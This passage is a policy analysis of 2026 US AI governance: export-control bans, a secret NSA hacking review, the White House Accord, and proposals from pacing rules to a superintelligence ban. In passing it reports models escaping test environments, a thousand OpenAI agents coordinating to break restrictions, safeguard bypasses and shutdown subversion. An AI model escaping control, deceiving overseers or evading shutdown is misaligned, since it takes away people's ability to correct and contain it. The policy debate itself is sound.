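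It is much less clear that using a model is an export. When a customer in Paris asks Fable a question, the answer goes to France but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commerce Department nevertheless asserted that providing access to a model is an export, and calls that position novel.

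The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards with a method that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about them and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

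Anthropic argues that if GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, Fable added no marginal risk and withdrawing it protected nobody. Officials could have checked this by running the same test on both models, but the order's benchmark was not due for another seven weeks. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

This made it easy to suspect a grudge. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. But his reaction does not show why Commerce acted. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix a serious flaw, officials had a reason to treat the company differently from a developer that cooperated.

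Commerce later authorised release to specific trusted partners, and Anthropic restored both models on July 1 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The 19-day ban was shorter than the longest review the order allows, but it took away models that people were already using, whereas a review takes place before customers depend on a model. On June 12, nobody at Anthropic could know how long the ban would last.

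### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone but changed its plans at the government's request.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI stated that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If so, officials could turn a customer away. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making government control of access permanent. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration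 had cleared the model for a broad launch.

This looks like an early version of the order's trusted-partner stage, but officials asked for it before they finished designing the framework. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had hired none of the experts it needed and now had an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. PYMNTS reports that he also thought the government was overreacting to safety concerns it should have foreseen.

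### Reviews under an unpublished framework

The White House says it finished the framework on August 1 but does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Companies can voluntarily submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, for government review under agreed security terms. The framework states that it does not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, once developers have released them. That leaves out the models that are hardest to withdraw, including those of several Chinese developers. A source told Axios that the arrangement depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

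The Commerce Department manages the reviews, although the order gives the central decision to the NSA. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October.

One of these was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already rated Critical for hacking under its own framework. The Next Web describes the government's review as voluntary. OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3 and held back only its advanced hacking functions, whereas customers had to wait for all of GPT-5.6. Because the government's framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers applied the NSA's threshold, or what would have happened if they had objected. At the launch, OpenAI's president cited the review and said that AGI had arrived, but a review focused on hacking could not support that claim.

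### Whether the system amounts to licensing

In an October article for Lawfare, Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He argues this more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but says the steps together let the government set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two products, so it had good reason to treat the next request as an order.

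The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, agree in their criticism of the order. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto "involuntary" approval system and cites the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

The order and the events of June look very different side by side:

| Question | The order | June 2026 |
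|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those that meet a classified standard for hacking ability | Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, before the standard was due |
| When does the government step in? | Before trusted partners get the model | After release for Anthropic's models, just before launch for OpenAI's |
| For how long? | Up to 30 days | 19 days for Anthropic's models, about 12 for GPT-5.6 |
| Who chooses the early users? | The developer and the government together | For GPT-5.6, reportedly the government, one customer at a time |
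| May the developer refuse? | Yes | Anthropic could not; OpenAI did not try |

The administration says the framework is voluntary and has created no licence. Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of its AI task force, told Curi that the worst mistake would be writing rules that assume "a static set of knowledge" and then have unintended consequences. The administration has publicly resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that officials privately admit that leaving the industry entirely alone is untenable.

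Conner calls the ban on Anthropic's models a "stark contradiction" of the order, but the text does not quite support him. The disclaimer says only that nothing in that section authorises a licence, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce relied on one of those powers, so the government could plausibly argue that the ban and the order are consistent.

But this defence supports Conner's larger point. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have made the permits mandatory without a statute, and courts would have quickly blocked an attempt. Export control law is a statute, and a letter issued under it takes effect at once. As long as officials can send another such letter, a developer has to consider what will happen if it declines a review.

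The description fits June better than September. The two known restrictions that Conner relies on predate the framework, and Astra's launch shows that a model with serious hacking abilities could get through a review without the launch of the whole model being limited. If OpenAI had refused the review and released Astra anyway, it would be much clearer how voluntary the system is.

An informal system may be worse for a developer than a licence. An applicant for a licence can usually read the standard, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. OpenAI had to wait for approval in June without any of these protections. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, instead criticises the order for creating a workable structure without making it mandatory. People who fear arbitrary officials and those who fear reckless companies could therefore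 both prefer a compulsory review with public rules.

Kupor's objection to static rules is a good reason not to put a test score in a statute, but it does not apply to the review procedure. A law could specify who decides, how long a review may take and where a developer can appeal, while leaving the agency free to change the test every month.

### What secrecy protects

A secret test is harder to game, because a developer that does not know the tasks cannot easily train a model to fail them. Publishing a good hacking test may also be dangerous, because it could reveal unfixed flaws or show which attacks the NSA can recognise.

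These reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions, less well to the threshold, and hardly at all to the framework. OpenAI publishes a description of its Critical level without publishing every test, so outsiders can argue about whether Astra met the description. If the government's standard for a covered model is the ability to break into well-protected systems without human help, it could likewise say so, and keep the exact score secret so that nobody could aim just below it.

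The order classifies only the benchmarking process and does not require officials to keep the framework secret. The framework presumably covers matters such as how developers submit a model, how the government protects it and how the two sides choose partners. Publishing those rules would not help anyone hack. Ropes & Gray notes that because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and nobody will have the usual chance to comment on a proposed federal standard. Even after the government has briefed a developer, most of the people training the model could still not know whether it is covered if they lack security clearances.

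The order gives a developer no way to appeal if it believes the NSA has misjudged its model, and by its own terms creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The public cannot check whether the NSA has wrongly placed a dangerous model just below the threshold. The European Union at least tells developers the numerical threshold that brings a model under its stricter rules, and lets them argue that their model does not belong there.

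Favouritism is another risk. Conner imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but the rules would give outsiders no way to find out if it did.

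Several groups have tried to get the framework released. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that Protect Democracy filed under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. The group wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published eight days later, a coalition asked the president to release the document. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

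Officials can publish a conclusion without releasing the classified work behind it. On December 3, after AI companies reported new weaknesses in cryptography, the White House repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government could similarly publish whether each model it reviews met the standard, how long the review took and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

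### A test of hacking only

The NSA's test would treat the two hypothetical models from the start of this subject very differently. The start-up's model, which can break into a hospital's records server but cannot plan the nurses' shifts, could meet the standard. The order refers to "AI models" without requiring them to be general, so it could cover a narrow model that the European and Californian laws miss. But the start-up would have to submit the model, and it would have little reason to do so if it did not know the model was dangerous.

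The large developer's assistant, which does most office jobs as well as people but cannot write an exploit, would not be a covered frontier model. The NSA would have no reason under the order to designate it, even if economists agreed that it was AGI. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or run a developer's research without human direction, would also fall outside the definition unless it could hack. Reviewers may consider other national-security concerns once they have a model, but the designation depends only on hacking ability.

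The term "covered frontier model" causes some confusion. Conner describes these models as general ones, in the usual sense of "frontier model", but the order's category includes only models with advanced hacking abilities, even ones that could be bad at everything else.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 the administration added a set of promises that cover more risks but involve no government test. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

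- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that its models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
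- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

The promise about unintended break-ins followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models escaped their test environments. The two-page Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord covers only the six companies that signed it, regardless of how capable other developers' models are.

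The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the resulting dates. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

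The companies can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, since an auditor who starts work on January 2 may have to wait four weeks for the standards used to judge the company. If each company writes its own minimum, six auditors could approve very different levels of safety.

Kupor and other officials expect securities law to give the audits force. This is plausible because once an auditor has told directors that the company's controls do not work, they can hardly assure investors otherwise, and an investor who lost money could use the report against them. This puts more pressure on a company than a promise alone would. But securities law punishes misleading statements, so a company that accurately told investors its model was dangerous could still release it. People the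 model harmed would have no claim as shareholders. If a company repeats an Accord promise in the safety framework that California requires, the state's attorney general could enforce that promise more directly.

The audits could still reveal things that the NSA's test would miss, because the auditors must examine how a company controls its models during training as well as what one model can do. The auditors report to the company's board, so how much anyone else learns will depend on whether the company publishes the findings.

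### "Super Intelligence" as a federal name

Despite its title, the Accord is not specifically about AI far beyond human ability. On the day Trump signed it, he also signed an executive order that told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. A federal document can therefore use "super intelligence" for a program that sorts letters by postcode, if that program already met the definition of AI.

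The word now has at least three meanings in American politics. Besides the sense researchers usually give it, it means something closer to AGI in the Sanders and Casar bill, and the administration uses it for any AI. A reader who finds the term in a government contract or press release therefore has to check who wrote the document and when.

The change could cause trouble in private contracts. Suppose an investor agrees to pay a developer when the developer "achieves super intelligence, as the federal government uses the term". On a literal reading, the developer could claim the money by building a spam filter. A seller could also advertise that its accounting software meets the government's description of super intelligence. The claim might be accurate, but the buyer still wouldn't know whether the software can do the accounts.

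## Deciding what should happen as systems near human level

Compliance with the June 2026 executive order is voluntary, and its standard covers only hacking. Between June and December 2026, executives and employees of AI companies and members of Congress proposed rules that would go further. The mildest would require companies to publish figures about their research, and the harshest would imprison people for building the artificial general intelligence described in OpenAI's charter.

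### Public reporting

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, 2026, calls for a law requiring OpenAI and its rivals to track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement. It also proposes common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents.

A reporting duty is a small burden, so imposing it on the wrong company does little harm. It can begin before anybody agrees on what AGI means, and it would also apply to developers that keep quiet about their aims. The public learned that Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop" because the company was selling shares, and a private company could have kept such a plan to itself. Enforcing stricter rules would require the same information, since an agency that wants to slow down research has to know how fast the research is going.

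The figures would depend on who measured them. Anthropic and METR both had access to Anthropic's data but disagreed about how to describe its speed-up. A common measure would help, and one candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to use it alongside other tests. Perplexity can show that models are improving, but not whether AI or people did the research behind the improvement.

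Reporting alone also has no consequence, so a developer could announce that AI now ran all its research and then carry on as before. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June plan could not block a release. But *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by September 10 the company wanted Congress to require independent assessment and evaluations that models must pass before deployment.

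### A standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, through which brokerages regulate their own industry under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

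Hassabis thinks AGI is probably only a few years away, but the rules could apply without anyone declaring that it had arrived. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough.

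A specialist body, unlike Congress, could replace a test within weeks of models learning to pass it. Hassabis also expects the "Frontier" label to carry prestige. If it does, developers would have less reason to score badly on purpose, but only as long as they valued the prestige more than avoiding the review.

The review comes before release, so a model that a company kept for its own research might never be reviewed. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was such a model. The problem would grow as developers came closer to automating their research, because they would have more reason to keep their best models to themselves.

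### Permission in stages

Anthropic's answer in June was a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests. Anthropic (2026) would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and use revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. In November its chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would also control what happens inside the company. A frontier model would meet a check at each stage:

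1. Before training starts, the developer assesses the risks, and the government can block the run.
2. Before the company uses the model internally, it makes another assessment, and the government can block that use too.
3. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after that, a model with "significantly greater capabilities" may not help to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen this wait substantially.
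4. Government agencies or testers they license examine the model, and the government can block its release.

Throughout, outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei also wants the law to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

This outline addresses recursive self-improvement at the stage where it would happen, before customers see the model. It also avoids having to define recursive self-improvement, which is difficult because AI companies have used AI for years for routine work such as filtering data, and no sharp line separates that from a model designing its successor alone. Under a waiting period, an inspector has to establish when the developer finished the model and what the company has used it for since, which is easier than judging how much of the research the model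 did.

#### How a waiting period works

Suppose a developer finishes a much stronger model every 90 days. If its researchers must wait 60 days before using each new model, they work with the previous one for 60 of every 90 days. With a 90-day wait, they are always one model behind. If AI then cut the cycle to 30 days, a 60-day wait would keep them two models behind. The restriction therefore tightens as progress speeds up, which fits Amodei's description of it as "a control rod".

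A developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the one before. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait, much as OpenAI's framework compares every model with the tools available in 2021.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate for artificial superintelligence (ASI) on a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The delay is modest because research continues with the best model already cleared, which is only slightly worse than the one waiting. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about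 3.5 to 5 months. The two estimates agree but are not independent, because both come from the same group's modelling. Lifland's also assumes, generously, that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

In September, Amodei argued that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it provided "even an extra year or two". A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, so the waiting period would have to be much longer, or the other checks would have to provide most of the extra time. Lifland doubts that regulators can judge reliably whether a model is safe enough to train or use, and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could measure more easily.

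In late November, OpenAI took a similar approach, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as people became more capable and more confident that AI was safe. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, and the first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how developers would pass the check. Astra, OpenAI's own product, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so a strict version of this check might have delayed it.

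### International limits

Rules in one country may only move the danger to another. Sam Altman therefore proposed an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, the forum would have leverage because only countries that accepted its rules could buy the best American AI and sell to the other members.

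The leverage from exclusion depends on how good the alternatives are. If a country outside the forum can download a free model that is six months behind, exclusion sets it back six months. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because inspectors can weigh uranium, but copying software leaves no material to measure. Large data centres are easier to find, so an inspector would probably start with the chips there.

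In July, employees of the leading developers made a more cautious request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatories at its launch and later more than 1,200. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (text in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. The letter does not specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide on one.

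That makes it easy to sign, but it is also sensible. Negotiators can't agree to a slowdown that neither side can verify, and verification methods take time to build. If governments waited for a disaster before starting, they would have no methods ready when it came.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would ban the kind of AI that developers aim to build, as well as limit the pace of development. It has four main parts.

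The first is a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar define this to include both AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks and AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A system needs to meet only one of these definitions, so the ban covers a harmless system that equals people at most mental work as well as one that could seize power.

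The second part bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

- "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- hacking into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
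- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also mentions the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which may be the sixth trait. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company.

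Third, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

The last part sets penalties of prison for individuals and, presumably, forced dissolution for companies. *Reason* reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

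#### OpenAI's mission under the bill

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most paid work. Such a system would exceed people across a broad range of mental tasks, so it would almost certainly be superintelligence under the bill. The bill's definition is easier to meet. It doesn't require autonomy, counts a tie with human performance, and requires only a "broad range" of tasks rather than most work, so OpenAI would probably break the law some time before it built AGI.

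Some news reports, such as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), describe the ban as applying only to AI that exceeds human ability. This narrower wording would exempt a system that only equalled people, but it would still rule out OpenAI's mission, since the charter requires AI to do better than people.

The bill even more clearly covers OpenAI's target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system by definition has the capacity to automate AI research, so OpenAI could not lawfully build it even if it were far below human level at everything else. The bill would also make Safe Superintelligence's entire business unlawful.

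Both hypothetical models described earlier would also be illegal, the office assistant because it matches people across a broad range of tasks, even though it can't write an exploit, and the start-up's model that breaks into the hospital's server because it has a precursor trait.

An announced target could also become evidence in court. Roughly, a person is reckless if they know about a serious risk and go ahead anyway. A company that had publicly said it intended to build an automated researcher could hardly claim to be surprised when it built one. Its lawyers would probably advise it to stop announcing targets, and regulators would then lose one of their earliest warnings.

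#### Models already in use

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw today's models, citing the bill's sponsors. When they introduced it, they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are traits the bill lists.

The first example is debatable. OpenAI's research agents work under human direction, so a defendant could argue that they have not automated the process. But the example also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" the process, and METR's estimate that AI was the main reason Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast would help a prosecutor. The hacking trait is harder to dispute, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking.

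Sanders and Casar could reply that the bill is meant to stop such models. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might keep a safer version of its model. But defenders against cyberattacks need models that can hack, which is why the June executive order promotes them. Similarly, a model that is good at designing vaccines may also be able to help make a biological weapon.

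The word "possess" could also apply to organizations other than developers. Read literally, it would cover a university that had downloaded a model to study how AI deceives people, and "fund" could cover the foundation that paid for the study. An exemption for licensed research would solve much of this.

#### The sponsors' case

Sanders argues it is irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems when their leaders admit they are losing control of the existing ones. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and the bill's sponsors say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Casar complains that the most advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and thinks superintelligence could go extremely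 right or extremely wrong.

The sponsors also present the bill as a way to hold developers to their promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous to control, and the sponsors say none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI had already disclosed its two-week pause and restricted Astra by then. The sponsors have better evidence in Anthropic's decision in February to withdraw its general promise to pause. If companies drop such promises when they become inconvenient, Congress has a good reason to make them legal requirements that companies can't revise.

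If superintelligence would probably be uncontrollable, a ban has one advantage over the other proposals, which is that nobody has to judge which superintelligence is safe. Under a testing regime, one dangerous model that passes by mistake might be enough for a catastrophe. Opponents of a ban reject the premise and point to the benefits that would be lost. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar also looks forward to medical breakthroughs and says the bill would not pause all AI, so the two disagree partly about whether those breakthroughs need human-level AI or only good specialised systems.

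The bill's ban is permanent, so even if someone convincingly solved the control problem, the ban would remain until Congress changed the law. The ban could instead be conditional. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 open letter, which the Center for AI Safety reported had more than 50,000 signatories, supported a prohibition that would end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported building it.

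#### Casar's narrower ban

In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority for the next Congress. Asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the larger bill. But Reason notes that the larger bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

A narrow bill could forbid a company to let an AI system start a large training run for its successor unless a named person has reviewed and approved the plan. Inspectors could check this from records, and the rule would not restrict ordinary use of AI in research. A company could still comply by having a manager approve plans that nobody understood, so the bill would also have to specify what the reviewer must know.

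Cappelletti thought the larger bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and although Democrats take control of both houses in January, President Trump could veto it. Casar hopes some Republicans will support the narrower version. A poll in early October found that 64 per cent of American adults think AI is developing too fast, but they may want very different remedies.

### Triggers, deciders and signs of failure

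| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | What would show it failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Developing frontier AI | The developer measures, ideally by a common method | A large speed-up becomes known through a leak or a prospectus before any report |
| Hassabis's standards body | Scores on chosen benchmarks | The body's board, with federal agencies | Outsiders find a dangerous ability soon after a model passes, or companies keep their best models internal |
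| Amodei's staged permission | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | A government agency | Research keeps accelerating while every developer formally observes the wait |
| Altman's forum | Shared standards still to be written | Participating governments | A major AI power stays out and loses little by it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None yet | Nobody yet | Developers automate their research before anyone can verify a slowdown |
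| Sanders and Casar's ban | Human-level ability or any precursor trait | The new department, prosecutors and courts | Prosecutors ignore most violations because every leading model is illegal, or the work moves abroad |
| Casar's ban on self-improvement | Self-improvement, not yet defined | Not yet stated | Companies keep a person in the process who approves everything |

### The charge of regulatory capture

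In early December, Axios reported that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the ban on Anthropic's Fable, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees, but in this debate it also means that large companies are asking for rules only they can afford. A $20 million review would cost 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one with sales of $100 million.

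In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a suspicion related to Sacks's, but from a very different position. He agrees that competition between AI companies is dangerous and wants regulation, but objects to letting the head of the leading company choose the pace.

The terms of Amodei's plan are a better test of the charge than his motives. Companies that want rules to protect them usually ask for federal law to override stricter state laws and for immunity from lawsuits if they comply. Amodei opposes both, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. If "significantly greater" means greater than any existing model, the waiting period would also mainly affect the leading company.

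Other parts look more self-interested. Amodei supports three bills to tighten export controls on chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. An agency that could block a model would depend on people who understood frontier AI, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. Hassabis's standards body would be even more exposed to industry influence, since the industry would fund it and at first help write its tests. Limits on hiring from the companies, funding through a fixed levy and tests that developers never see would reduce this risk. Letting states keep their own rules would also help, because a company would then have to capture several regulators.

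The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to change who writes the tests and who pays for them, but it is a weak argument for leaving the companies unregulated, since they would then set their own rules.

### Countries that stay outside

Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the 60-day wait delayed American AI by 126 days and did not slow China, it would use up a third to two thirds of that lead. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could use up all of it, because advanced development could not resume until Congress had created a department and the department had written rules.

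This probably overstates the loss, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly. How much the remaining loss matters depends on the danger. Every lost month matters if the main fear is that China will gain military superiority. But if the main fear is that nobody can control superintelligence, winning the race offers no protection, and a lead of a few months is useful mainly because it gives developers time to work on safety.

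Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants a pause soon, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he supports coordinating with China on safety.

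China also has to gain something from a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a start. But on September 22 Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and neither country has accepted the inspections that a limit on both would need.

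### Whether developers would accept limits

One can reasonably doubt that a company will accept limits on what it exists to build, and the limits developers have imposed on themselves so far have been small. Anthropic announced in November that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei wants the law to require at least 60. It also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

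Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' explanation. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but if one slows alone, it loses ground and the danger remains. A company in this position can sincerely want a law that requires a 60-day wait while waiting only 14 days itself. The 14-day wait did not alarm investors, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

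The explanation can be tested, because it no longer applies once the rule covers everyone. If Anthropic and OpenAI mean what they propose, they should support a bill with a specific waiting period and a regulator with the power to refuse approval, and keep supporting it when it delays a product they need. A company that praised the principle and then lobbied for a shorter wait, a vaguer threshold or a weaker regulator would confirm the critics' suspicion.

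Even sincere support would not settle whether human-level AI should be built at all. In their plans, the developers set conditions for building it and limit how fast they may do so, but they all assume that somebody will eventually build it. Sanders and Casar would forbid that, so no waiting period, however long, would satisfy both sides.
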